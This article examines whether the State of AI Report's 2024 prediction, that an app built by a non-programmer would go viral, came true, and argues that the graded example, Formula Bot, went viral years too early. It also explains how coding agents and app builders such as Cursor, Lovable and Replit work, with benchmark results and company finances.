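# The State of AI Report's 2024 prediction that a non-programmer's app would go viral

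## What did the report predict in October 2024?

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck on artificial intelligence by the investor Nathan Benaich and Air Street Capital, the venture capital firm he runs. The first edition appeared in 2018. Each edition covers recent research, business, politics and safety work, and ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The report grades these predictions a year later.

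The seventh edition came out on 10 October 2024. Its second prediction was about people who cannot program: Benaich and Chalmers (2024), in *State of AI Report*, expected one of them to make an app or website that would go viral within a year. (Alex Chalmers, the co-author, was Air Street's platform lead and wrote much of its commentary on AI.)

### How the authors grade themselves

The State of AI Report grades each of its predictions as a hit, a partial or a miss, with one line of justification. Its accuracy page defines a partial as a prediction that pointed in the right direction but failed a specific condition, for instance because the right event happened at the wrong size (State of AI Report, 2026). Through the 2026 edition, the report had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

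According to the accuracy page, each prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", and nobody may edit the wording after publication. The page also includes a warning to treat partial grades with some suspicion, since the forecasters grade their own predictions.

In practice the grading has been looser than this, at least in the October 2024 deck's review of the ten predictions from 2023. One prediction was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024. Benaich and Chalmers marked it as a yes because it "had already happened last year" with "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that imitated the voices of Drake and the Weeknd. They also mentioned a song that reached number 27 in Germany. But "Heart on My Sleeve" spread in April 2023, six months before the prediction, and reaching number 27 in Germany doesn't meet the prediction's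 terms.

Another 2023 prediction was that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. According to a note in the scorecard in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the 2024 deck broadened this to "acquires or builds". The verdict is a hit, although neither the deck nor the scorecard names an acquisition. A prediction about an investigation during the 2024 US election got a partial, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time". The authors admitted misses, grading three of the ten predictions a no, but they tended to grade in their own favor where the wording allowed it.

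### What the wording commits to

The prediction is one line on slide 205, under the heading "10 predictions for the next 12 months". It reads, "An app or website created solely by someone with no coding ability will go ...". The slide gives no reasons and no resolution criteria, which are the rules careful forecasters write down in advance to settle what will count as a yes. Measured against the standard on the accuracy page, the prediction has a deadline, but it gives an example instead of a threshold and doesn't name an event.

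"Solely" most naturally rules out other people, such as a co-founder who programs or a freelancer who repairs the login page. It is less clear whether it also rules out machines. If a language model writes every line, a strict reader could object that the person did not create the app solely. The State of AI Report can hardly have meant that, but the wording doesn't settle it. Products that spread quickly also tend to attract help, and it is unclear whether an app would still count if one person built it alone and then hired an engineer to keep it running as visitors rushed in.

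"No coding ability" describes the person and doesn't specify how the app is built. An app written entirely by a model would count if its creator were a florist, but not if its creator were a professional programmer. Many people fall in between, such as designers who know some HTML (the language that lays out web pages), product managers who have worked beside engineers for years, and anyone who once took a course. Outsiders can rarely check a founder's skills and mostly rely on the founder's own account. Founders have some reason to play down their skills, because it makes a better story.

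"Go viral" has no agreed numerical threshold. People use the phrase for anything that spreads quickly from person to person, which could mean an afternoon of attention on Reddit or several months of growth.

The App Store example is less definite than it looks. Apple doesn't publish its exact formula, but its charts rank apps mainly by new downloads over a short recent period. Each country's store has separate charts for free and paid apps, and more for each category. A place in the top 100 could therefore mean thousands of downloads a day in the main American chart for free apps, or a handful in a narrow category in a small country. A rank also doesn't show whether people keep the app, use it or pay for it. The prediction includes websites too, but they can't appear in the App Store charts.

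The "e.g." makes the Top-100 an example, not a condition. Some readers missed this. Learn Prompting's *Key Takeaways from State of AI Report 2024 and 2025 Predictions*, for example, says the app or website will go viral *and* break into the Top-100, which is a much harder test.

The prediction never mentions AI, but it was almost certainly meant to involve it. The launch essay, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report 2024* (2024), lists "generative software" second among the themes of the ten predictions. On the edition's archive page, *State of AI Report 2024*, Benaich (2024) uses the phrase "AI-generated products". DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch also took the prediction to be about AI, and its summary of the deck, *A Year of Contending Forces*, lists it under the claim that generative AI "will hit big". The blurb for The MAD Podcast's *State of AI 2024* (2024), a November 2024 interview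 with Benaich, is vaguer. It lists as a topic how "a generative AI app" could top Apple's charts, which could equally mean an app with AI inside it or an app that AI wrote.

The intention is fairly clear, but the published sentence is broader and would also cover a website that someone made with older tools and no AI. According to the archive page, fixed wording guards against "a broader claim that is easier to satisfy after the fact", but the wording of this prediction was already broad when it was published.

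### How a non-programmer could build software that month

In October 2024 someone who could not program had roughly three ways to make software without hiring anyone.

The oldest was a **no-code platform**, a tool in which a person assembles an app from visual blocks and rules and writes no program text. Bubble, one of the best known, dates from 2012, ten years before ChatGPT. The user drags a button onto a page, sets a rule for what happens when a visitor clicks it, and leaves Bubble to run the result on its servers. Learning to do this well takes effort, and the rules have a good deal in common with programming, but there is no code to type. (Benaich's evidence when he graded the prediction a hit in 2025 was a Bubble site, Formula Bot.)

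A person could also ask a chatbot for code and move it by hand. Neowin's *Artifacts are now generally available in Claude.ai* describes how users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude copied code from the conversation into a text editor and opened it in a new browser tab. If something broke, the user pasted the error message back into the chat and tried again. This was tolerable for a single page. But an app with user accounts and stored data also needs a server and a database, and the chatbot could only explain how to set those up.

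A **coding agent** removes most of that carrying back and forth. It is a language model that writes and edits code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, with little or no human editing. In October 2024, such agents were new and not very reliable.

Many people would now call the AI-based methods **vibe coding**, which means making software by telling an AI what you want and judging the result by using it, without reading the code. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025, almost four months after the report came out. Assembling a site in Bubble by hand is not vibe coding, because the person makes every choice and doesn't need to use AI.

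Most of the AI tools on offer were only weeks or months old:

| Tool | Maker | Available from | What it was in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Anysphere | 2023 | A code editor with a language model inside, mainly for programmers |
| GPT Engineer | Anton Osika | June 2023 as open-source code, later as a website | A generator of web apps from descriptions; it became Lovable in late 2024 |
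| Claude Artifacts | Anthropic | June 2024 as a preview, 27 August 2024 for all users | A window beside the chat in which small programs run |
| Replit Agent | Replit | September 2024 | An agent that writes a web app and puts it online, for paying subscribers |
| Bolt.new | StackBlitz | Early October 2024 | An agent that builds and runs web apps inside a browser tab |

Of these, Claude Artifacts probably reached the most non-programmers, because it came with a chatbot they might already be using. It became generally available on 27 August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *28th August 2024*). By then, users had made tens of millions of artifacts, including documents and diagrams as well as code, according to Anthropic's *Artifacts are now generally available*.

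Cursor was the most talked-about tool. Messina began *Replit Agent*, his introduction to Replit's tool on the launch site Product Hunt, by conceding that "Cursor is all the rage". But Cursor opened onto files of code, which are not much help to someone who can't read them. Replit wanted a wider audience, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, spoke of "making software creation accessible to everyone" in Maginative's *Tell Replit's AI Agent Your App Idea, and It'll Code and Deploy*. Eight days after the report came out, he was the guest on the Lightcone Podcast's *Now Anyone Can Code* (2024).

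Beginners who used these tools mostly got web apps. To get an app into the App Store, they also had to package it for the iPhone, pay Apple's annual developer fee and pass Apple's review. The report's one example of success, an App Store app, was therefore about the hardest kind for a non-programmer to achieve.

### What the deck has on coding tools

Slide 205 gives no reasons for the prediction, but some earlier slides come close to giving some. Slide 111 covers Claude Artifacts and V0, a similar tool from the web-hosting company Vercel. Benaich and Chalmers write that running code in the browser lets users refine a program with the AI and helps "reduce the barrier for creating software products". They show a playable game of Minesweeper that each tool made from a single prompt. However, neither the slide's title nor the launch essay's description of Artifacts is about people who cannot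 code. The title calls the tools "interactive developer sidekicks", and the essay describes Artifacts as a developer favourite.

Slide 117 covers the business of coding assistants. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type, was by far the most widely used, and a group of start-ups had each raised between $60 million and $626 million. Slide 119 covers Devin, which the start-up Cognition launched in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Cognition reached a $2 billion valuation within six months, but Devin's users were divided, and its critics objected that it needed manual intervention. This is a bigger problem for a non-programmer, who is not equipped to intervene. The deck's text does not mention Cursor, Replit, Bolt.new or Lovable.

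### How it looked to a reader the next day

On 11 October, a blogger who writes as 0x4d44 (2024) discussed the prediction in *The future of software IDEs*, saying the idea had been "unthinkable" twelve months earlier. (An IDE is the program in which developers write and test their code.) Models could produce code then, but it was often buggy, and asking the model to repair it "nearly always made things worse". This explains well why the prediction could seem bold. A programmer can fix a broken program from a model, but someone who can't code is stuck, so the quality of a model's first draft hardly mattered until the model could debug its own work.

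The blogger thought that Claude and o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released that September, had changed this, and that the prediction would "quite likely" come true. The blogger also thought that only small applications of around 200 lines were possible at the time, and that programs of 100,000 lines would come later. This limit was compatible with the prediction, because 200 lines is enough for a simple game or a calculator, and simple things sometimes go viral.

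All of this assumes that AI would write the app. Taken literally, the prediction was much more likely to come true, because people who could not program had been publishing websites through Bubble for years, and at least one had already gone viral.

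## Did the prediction come true by October 2025?

Benaich (2025), in *State of AI Report 2025*, graded this prediction a hit. The report's release on 9 October 2025 closed the twelve-month prediction window that began on 10 October 2024. Its scorecard justifies the grade in one line: "Formula Bot (built on Bubble) hit 100k visitors overnight, $30k in 3 months."

Those figures match other accounts of the site, but they date from 2022. Formula Bot went viral more than two years before the prediction, so it can't have made the prediction come true. A different app may have done so, but the evidence for that is weak.

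### How David Bressler built Formula Bot

Formula Bot began as Excel Formula Bot, a web page where visitors described a calculation in plain English and got back a spreadsheet formula. MacCormick (2022), in *An Excel Formula Bot*, asked it for the smallest non-zero value in a range and got a correct answer, as good as any that people had suggested in an online discussion the week before. When he asked for the tenth prime number, it gave him a function called PRIMENUMBER, which doesn't exist in Excel.

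David Bressler, who made the site, had worked in analytics for 11 years and didn't know how to code. He started it on paternity leave, after his Twitter feed filled up with people building AI products without code. He said in No Code MBA's interview *Growing Excelformulabot to $30,000 in just 3 months* that he had never used Bubble before but it came naturally, because it is "all logic-building", like Excel. The first version took him a couple of days. He paid $25 a month for Bubble and $10 for a web address.

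The formulas came from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Bubble passed each visitor's request to OpenAI and displayed the reply. MacCormick (2022), in *Excel Formula Bot, OpenAI and No-Code*, reports that Bressler also got the initial idea for the project, and an available web address for it, from a chat with OpenAI's model.

Bressler posted the site on Reddit, and 100,000 people visited it overnight, according to No Code MBA's *No code success story* (2023). It then spread to TikTok, where he recalled one video about it getting some five million views. The traffic was expensive because OpenAI charged him for every request, and he had not required a login or limited use. Bubble (2025), in a case study of its customer, puts the bill at about $5,000 for the first couple of weeks. After a few months, Bressler was down $10,000.

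He added a paid plan and kept building at night after his day job. By the time of the No Code MBA interview, three months after launch, he had taken in just over $30,000, and subscriptions were bringing in $4,200 a month. Both figures are revenue before expenses, which included OpenAI's fees.

### The date

MacCormick published his first article on 25 July 2022, after reading about the bot in a newsletter the weekend before, and his second on 28 July. BGR's *Game-Changer For Excel*, which embeds a Microsoft tweet of 22 July, reports that visitors had already generated almost 322,000 formulas. This was probably before the paid plan, because the site was still asking for donations. On 9 August, Hackaday tested the bot and judged it "little more than a parlor trick".

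Bubble's case study dates Bressler's paternity leave to 2023. The 2022 articles rule this out, and even a 2023 launch would have come before the prediction window.

The justification probably did not come from the case study, which contains neither the 100,000 visitors nor the $30,000. Both figures are in No Code MBA's article, last updated on 8 September 2023, thirteen months before Benaich and Chalmers published the prediction. The $30,000 figure is older than that, since it matches the interview, which probably took place in the autumn of 2022, three months after the launch.

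### Formula Bot against the wording

Formula Bot fits the prediction fairly well, except for its date. It is a website, and it drew 100,000 visitors in one night, which most people would call viral.

"No coding ability" is a reasonable description of Bressler, though he is the source of it. Bubble adds that his experience with databases and analytics platforms gave him useful technical knowledge.

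"Solely" is harder to judge. Bressler told No Code MBA that he had built the whole web application "without one line of code". The exceptions were two add-ons that put the bot inside Excel and Google Sheets. Other people wrote these entirely in code. A lenient grader could ignore the add-ons, because the web page seems to have gone viral without them.

Bressler built Formula Bot himself, laying out the pages and setting the rules, and used GPT-3 only to answer visitors. If Benaich and Chalmers meant AI-generated software, as their other writing suggests, Formula Bot is the wrong kind of example.

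The best defence of the grade is that the prediction, taken literally, doesn't mention AI. Learn Prompting's summary of the 2024 deck labelled it "No-code App Success". Formula Bot also kept growing, and had reached a million users by the time Bubble published its case study on 23 April 2025, about halfway through the prediction window. Perhaps the graders had this later growth in mind and quoted the older figures because they were more striking.

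This doesn't fit the prediction well either. Bubble says only that the millionth user came less than two years after the launch. Counting from the real launch in July 2022, that would be before July 2024, and so before the prediction.

By April 2025, Bressler was also no longer working alone. Two agency developers were spending about 20 hours a week on Formula Bot and doing most of the technical work. "While it's a one-person company, it's also not a one-person company," he told Bubble. He had first hired help when subscriptions reached about $5,000 a month, probably well before the prediction window opened, since they were at $4,200 three months after launch. He had made the site alone when it went viral in 2022, but other people did some of the work on the version with a million users.

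### Better candidates inside the window

The prediction could still have come true through some other app. Several apps with AI-written code went viral between October 2024 and October 2025, but the well-known ones usually had a programmer among their makers.

WikiTok, which lets people scroll through Wikipedia articles as they would through TikTok videos, appeared in February 2025. *AI-Powered Development* (Seitz, 2025) presented it as a sign of where software was heading, because it took only 90 minutes to build with Claude and Cursor. But its maker, Isaac Gemal, was already a software developer, so it doesn't fulfill the prediction. Neither does the flight game that Pieter Levels made with Cursor that month, which spread widely on X, because Levels had been programming his own websites for about a decade.

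Tea, an app in which women warn each other about men they have dated, had the best chart position, becoming the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in July 2025. Some people called it vibe-coded after a data leak that month. But Tea dates from 2023, when AI tools could not have done much of the work, and its founder, Sean Cook, reportedly relied on hired developers.

People also published a great many apps with Lovable during the window, and one of them may qualify. This would be hard to check because no chart shows whether an app's maker can code.

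The most promising candidate is a Chinese app whose name roughly means "kitten fill light" (a fill light is a lamp for taking photos). According to *AI开发工具，真能帮你开发以前要花钱的功能？* (购机风向标, 2026), an article on the news portal Sina, a young man who had studied economics made the app with AI in one hour because his girlfriend had trouble lighting her pictures. Four hours after release, it topped Apple's paid app chart.

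If the article's account is right, the app meets almost every term of the prediction and also fits its App Store example. But the source is poor. The article is AI-generated, according to a note at the end, and its story comes from a social media post. It omits the maker's name and the launch date. The app seems to date from late 2024, which would be early in the prediction's window. If someone confirmed the date and the maker's background, the prediction would deserve its hit, though based on a different example.

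Without that confirmation, none of these apps clearly meets every term.

### After the window

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and humans watch, drew worldwide attention within days of its launch in late January 2026, almost four months too late for the prediction. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, said that he had not written a line of the code and that AI had built the site from his vision of the architecture. But he had been running technology start-ups for years and may have been able to code, so it is doubtful that he counts as a non-programmer.

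DualShot Recorder fits the prediction much better. Derrick Downey Jr., who makes videos about the squirrels that visit his Los Angeles patio, wanted to film in vertical and horizontal format at the same time. *How the internet’s favorite squirrel dad made the hottest camera app* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he is not a software developer and that his first attempt, with ChatGPT in 2025, failed. He later tried again, mainly with Claude, and had a working app after three or four months of prompting. It went on sale for $6.99 and was Apple's number-one paid app within 12 hours. Downey says it stayed there for eight days.

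Accounts of the launch differ slightly. Gizchina's *A Simple Camera App for iPhone Dominates the U.S. App Store* (2026) dates it to 1 April and mentions a number one ranking only among paid photo and video apps. Black Enterprise's *Content Creator Derrick Downey Jr’s ‘DualShot Recorder’ App Rises To No. 1* reports, as Johnson does, that the app topped the paid chart. The App Store data behind App Pricing Lab's *DualShot Recorder* (2026) gives a release date of 27 March and shows the app still 21st among paid apps on 2 May.

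Downey had well over a million followers on each of Instagram and TikTok, an advantage few beginners have. He also looked into the code and checked Claude's answers repeatedly, so he may have picked up some programming. Even so, DualShot Recorder seems to meet every term of the prediction except the deadline, which it missed by almost six months. Downey's failure in 2025 and success in 2026 are only one person's experience, but they suggest the prediction was right about the direction but slightly early.

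### What a different grade does to the score

The State of AI Report's accuracy page lists five hits, two partials and three misses for the 2024 predictions. Air Street Press (2025) gave the score as "5/10", which counts only the hits. Counting each partial as half a hit would make it 6/10.

| Grade for this prediction | 2024 predictions, hits only | 2024 predictions, half credit for partials | All 69 predictions, half credit for partials |
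|---|---|---|---|
| Hit (as published) | 50% | 60% | 57.2% |
| Partial | 40% | 55% | 56.5% |
| Miss | 40% | 50% | 55.8% |

On the evidence that the graders cited, the prediction was a miss. People who can't code were clearly getting closer to what Benaich and Chalmers described, which is a reason to grade it a partial, but the State of AI Report has been strict about timing elsewhere. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019, and the grade stood even though chips were at the center of American export controls by 2022. The report defends this policy on the accuracy page by saying that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". By that standard, DualShot Recorder came too late to count and Formula Bot came much too early.

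This was also the second year running in which the State of AI Report counted an earlier event as a hit, after the AI song "Heart on My Sleeve". The report at least acknowledged that the song was from the year before, whereas its line on Formula Bot doesn't indicate the app's age. If both grades became misses, the record since 2018 would fall from 57% to 54% with half credit, and from 48% to 45% on hits alone. That is a small change over 69 predictions, but one generous grade out of ten raises a single year's score by ten percentage points.

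### A version that two strangers would grade alike

The prediction is hard to judge mostly because it uses terms that can't be checked against a record. A better version would replace "no coding ability" with facts about the person's past, such as jobs and courses, and "go viral" with a position on a named chart for a set number of days. A single day wouldn't be enough because paid apps can chart with far fewer downloads than free ones.

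The rule about working alone needs an end date, or else a founder who hires an engineer after succeeding would spoil the result. The app must also be new, which would have excluded Formula Bot at once. Websites are best left out, since outsiders can only estimate their traffic. Finally, someone has to bear the burden of proof, and it should be the forecaster. The prediction might then read:

> Between 10 October 2024 and 9 October 2025, an app will spend at least seven days in the top 100 of Apple's overall free or overall paid iPhone chart, in the United States or mainland China, according to Sensor Tower's records. The app must have first become available on or after 10 October 2024, and AI must have written most of its code. Up to the seventh day on the chart, only one person may have designed, written or edited any part of it. Before starting the app, that person must never have held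 a programming job, taken a programming course or released any software. The maker must have confirmed these facts in an interview published by 9 October 2025. The prediction is graded a miss if any condition fails or lacks evidence.

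## How do Cursor, Lovable and Replit turn a description into an app?

Derrick Downey Jr. made DualShot Recorder by asking Claude for a change, trying the result and asking again. Cursor, Lovable and Replit run the same cycle but automate most of it. (SpaceX, which bought Cursor in 2026, renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The old name is still the more familiar one.)

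### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it relies on the software around it, called a **harness**, to open files and start programs. When the model writes a request in a set format, such as "run this command", the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's context, which is everything the model receives before it produces its next output. The model has no memory between steps, so the harness sends the growing record back each time.

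A typical job goes like this:

1. The user types a request. The harness puts it into the context, along with standing instructions from the product's maker, a list of tools and some of the project's files.
2. The model drafts a plan. Some tools show it to the user first. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* describes a mode in which the user can approve the plan, comment on single steps or rewrite it before any work starts.
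3. The model creates or edits files.
4. The harness installs what the program needs and runs it, usually in a container, a sealed-off space where mistakes can't damage anything else.
5. The harness returns the outcome, which may be an error message, a test result or a screenshot of the page.
6. The model repairs what looks wrong and goes back to step 3. It stops when it judges the work finished or reaches a limit on time or money. The user then tries the app, and any complaint starts another round.

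*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of feedback, including feedback from the compiler (which checks and translates code), from running the program and from people. A vibe coder supplies only the human feedback, so finding problems that don't show on the screen depends on the other kinds.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) recorded this loop while 16 models built web apps from written descriptions. The models had 22 tools but made about 95% of their calls to five of them, which ran commands, edited files, operated a browser, queried the database and changed its structure. Models that used the browser more, mainly to test their own work, tended to build better apps (correlation 0.72). GPT-5.2 opened the browser about 26 times per app and passed 54% of the tests, while GPT-5.2-Codex opened it nine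 times and passed 38%.

Stronger models may test more, so this doesn't prove that testing helps. But the same pattern appears within single models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to existing software, runs in which the model tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. That held for all three models compared, after adjusting for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run.

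Stopping at the right moment is also hard. In Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), some weaker models submitted unfinished work with plenty of time left, and others kept changing files until time ran out, leaving a broken app.

### What the surrounding product adds

When the loop ends, there is a working program in a container, but nobody else can use it yet. A programmer knows what remains to be done. For everyone else, an **app builder** such as Lovable or Replit supplies the missing parts:

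- A template, which is a half-built project in a combination of languages and libraries that the model handles well.
- Hosting, meaning a server that stays on and a web address that leads to it.
- A database, so that the app still has its data when the visitor closes the page.
- Login, including password storage and the email for people who forget theirs.
- A connection to a payment company such as Stripe.
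- Saved versions, so that the user can undo a change that broke something.

Being able to restore an earlier version matters more to a beginner than to a programmer, because someone who can't read the code can't find the bad edit and may have no other way to fix the app. In *Vibe coding for clinicians*, a guide for doctors with little or no coding experience, Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) recommend saving a version at each milestone. They also recommend asking for one small change at a time, because sweeping requests can alter parts of the app that were fine.

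Much of the value is in the joins between the parts. Vals AI found that weaker models often got stuck on telling the web page where to find its database, and some never managed it. An app builder can set up that connection once for all its customers. Builders, in turn, buy in many of the parts. a16z's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2025) attributes their sudden appearance partly to companies such as Resend, Clerk and Supabase, which sell ready-made email, login and databases. (a16z is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in both Cursor and Replit.)

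Ong and colleagues point out that this convenience comes with lock-in. The whole project is on the builder's platform, and a person who can't code will struggle to move it.

### A booking page with accounts

Suppose a hairdresser types this into an app builder:

> Make a booking page for my salon. Customers sign up with their email and phone number, see which times are free and book one. They can cancel. I need to see all the bookings.

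The agent might create a sign-up page, a calendar page, a page where customers see their own bookings and a page for the hairdresser. It would also set up a database with a table of customers and a table of bookings. Each row of the bookings table would hold a time, a name, a phone number and the customer's account number. The hairdresser could try the app a few minutes later.

The request doesn't specify who may read the bookings table, so the agent has to decide. Many AI-built apps use Supabase, where the page in the visitor's browser accesses the database directly. A rule attached to the table, called row-level security, protects the data by limiting which rows each account can read. The sensible first choice is `auth.uid() = customer_id`, which lets customers read only their own bookings.

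This rule is safe, but it breaks the calendar. The page can't read other people's bookings, so it shows their times as free, and two customers book Tuesday at three. One quick repair is to change the rule to `true`, which lets everyone read every row. This corrects the calendar, but anyone who knows how to query the database can now download every customer's name and phone number, even though the page doesn't display them.

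A better repair would give the calendar a list of taken times without names and make the database reject a second booking for the same time, though the two repairs would look identical on the screen.

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, a 2026 paper, explains that vibe coding suits visual apps because they are slow for a person to build but easy to judge. Permission rules are an exception, because using an app, or running automatic tests that click through it, reveals only the rules that are too strict. Tran and colleagues attributed 15% of the failures in working apps to the app blocking something it should have allowed, most commonly because of a badly set row-level rule. They didn't test for security holes, so an app that let everyone read everything could still have earned full marks.

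### Three products and Bubble

| | Cursor | Lovable | Replit | Bubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for | Programmers | People who don't code | At first learners and programmers, now largely people who don't code | People who don't code |
| What the user works with | Files of code and a chat | A chat and a live preview | A chat and a preview, with the files close at hand | A visual page editor and lists of rules |
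| Who works out the logic | The model, with a programmer checking | The model | The model | The user |
| Hosting and database | The user arranges them | Included | Included | Included |

Cursor would write the hairdresser's booking page at least as well as Lovable or Replit, but it would leave the hairdresser with a folder of files and the job of deciding where to host them. Its latest version is aimed even more at professionals. According to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, the rebuilt agent window can run dozens or even hundreds of agents in parallel. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, sees checking the agents' work as the new bottleneck, and the hairdresser can't do that checking.

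Replit has changed the most of the three. For years it was a place to write and run code in a browser, popular with students because they didn't have to install anything. After launching its agent, it turned towards people who had never written code, and in January 2025 its chief executive, Masad, said the company no longer cared about professional coders. Replit still includes the older workspace, so users who want to learn can open the files.

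These audiences overlap. According to a16z, 23% of visitors to Bolt, a rival of Lovable, also visited Cursor in January 2025. This is probably because programmers use app builders for quick first drafts.

With Bubble, the hairdresser would have to define a booking, place the calendar, and write a rule that creates a booking when a customer clicks a time that has none. While writing that rule, the hairdresser would have to decide how to handle double bookings. Bubble users can get privacy rules wrong too, but they set the rules themselves and can read them afterwards. Bubble now has AI that generates apps, but Formula Bot predates it and did not use the loop described above.

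### How much of the result comes from the harness?

*State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a controlled study of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behavior). The researchers kept the weights fixed and changed only the tools, context and feedback around the model. Its success rate on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. With 100 tasks, the gain is uncertain by several points, but it is large for a change that involved no training.

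Other experiments suggest that this is near the upper end. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses on 350 tasks. One of them, nanobot, scored 10.3 percentage points below the best harness when it ran Qwen 3.6-flash, but only 2.1 points below with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that none of three harnesses came first with every model, and that all three succeeded 87% to 89% of the time on 400 spreadsheet tasks.

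*SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of harness hardly affected the accuracy of Kimi K3 or of GLM-5.3, a successor to the model in Benaich's example. The third model, Inkling, lost six to seven points in the worst harness. Cost varied more. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens (the chunks of text that providers charge for) per solved task in one harness as in another.

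A poor harness can hold a model back. *Beyond the Model* (2026) attributes the benefit of good harnesses mainly to better-organized tools and more disciplined searching through the code. Decent harnesses now seem to differ mostly in cost.

But these experiments all use tasks that can be checked automatically, and most of the tasks are repairs to existing software. None measures how much hosting, login or an undo button is worth to someone who couldn't set them up. The hairdresser needs those parts for customers to be able to open the booking page, which makes a much bigger difference than 13 points.

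### Scores for building whole apps

Vibe Code Bench comes closest to testing what the hairdresser wants. Its 100 app descriptions are in non-technical language, and 50 of them count towards the published scores. A model gets up to five hours to build an app in a container with a browser, a database, and test versions of email and payments. A second AI agent then clicks through roughly ten tests of the finished app, such as creating an account, posting a message, commenting on it and signing out. The score is the average share of tests that an app passes.

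In March 2026, Tran and colleagues reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score, 61.8%. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's table with 83.5%. The real improvement is probably larger, because since 23 November an app has had to complete every step of a test to pass it. Before then, completing 90% of the steps was enough.

Prices have fallen even faster. GPT-5.3-Codex took 76 minutes and cost $11.91 per app. In December, Muse Ember scored 64% under the stricter grading, taking less than three minutes and costing five cents. Claude Fable 5.2 took 41 minutes and cost $22.

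A score of 83.5% means that the average app fails one or two of its ten tests, not that five apps in six work. A failed test could involve a rare case or something as basic as the sign-up form. Vals AI notes that no model consistently produces apps that pass every test. In the March results, the five best models produced a perfect app only 9% of the time, and 13% of their apps scored zero. Outside services were a particular weakness. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71% of the tests on apps that needed neither email nor payments, but 30% on the seven apps that needed both. An app that takes deposits and sends reminders for a salon would be in the harder group, although today's models would presumably do better on it.

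The benchmark is easier than real use in one way, because product managers edited the descriptions, making them clearer than most beginners' requests. It is harder in another, because there is no user to point out mistakes and ask for repairs. Every model also runs in the same harness, OpenHands, so the table ranks models and doesn't show whether Lovable is better than Replit.

*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 coding agents detailed design mockups of 18 apps instead of descriptions, then checked whether each button and field was present and whether it worked. The best combined score in May 2026 was 0.55 out of 1 for websites and 0.38 for Android apps. On websites, 13 of the 14 agents were better at putting controls on the page than at making them work, and 90% of the audited sites had at least one control that did nothing.

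### Growth and ownership

The usual measure of growth for these companies is annualized revenue, typically one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This measure makes a company look stronger than it is if its customers sign up for a month and leave. Outside figures for Cursor come from Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (2026), a PitchBook analyst note (2026), and a Barchart news item (2026). The figures for Lovable and Replit come from the companies themselves.

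| Date | Product | Annualized revenue | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cursor | $65 million | Sacra |
| February 2025 | Cursor | $100 million | Sacra |
| Early 2025 | Lovable | $17 million | Lovable, in a16z |
| April 2025 | Cursor | $200 million | Sacra |
| July 2025 | Lovable | $100 million | Lovable |
| September 2025 | Replit | $150 million | Replit |
| November 2025 | Cursor | Over $1 billion | Cursor |
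| Spring 2026 | Cursor | $2 billion | PitchBook |
| June 2026 | Cursor | $2.6 billion | Barchart |
| Mid-2026 | Cursor | About $4 billion | Sacra |

The last two figures conflict. Cursor brought in $608 million between 14 August and the end of September 2026, according to a SpaceX regulatory filing reported by 凤凰网. That is about $4.6 billion a year, which fits Sacra's estimate better unless sales nearly doubled over the summer. The $608 million is also the firmest number available for any of the three products, because it is revenue reported to a regulator rather than a projection.

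Investors valued Cursor's maker, Anysphere, at $29.3 billion in November 2025. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed a partnership with an option to buy the company for $60 billion. PitchBook expected the purchase to depend on whether Cursor could train a leading coding model on SpaceX's chips, and reported that SpaceX would owe $10 billion if it didn't buy the company. In June, days after its stock market debut, SpaceX told regulators that it would make the purchase entirely in shares, according to Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* (2026). The deal took effect on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

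The sale made Cursor less neutral, because it had grown by offering models from several competing companies and one of them now owned it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. The models were still available in early December, after an extension with no announced end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Grok Build was previously the name of xAI's own coding tool, which runs in a terminal (a window for typed commands). SpaceX now uses the name for both products.

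Lovable and Replit remained much smaller. Investors valued Lovable at $1.8 billion in July 2025 and $6.6 billion that December, and Replit at $3 billion in September 2025. Lovable claimed nearly eight million users in November 2025, and Replit claimed more than 40 million that September. These user figures are about a year old and count accounts. Replit's total includes people who joined as students long before it had an agent, and neither figure shows how many users finished an app.

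## Can people who cannot code now build apps that many people use?

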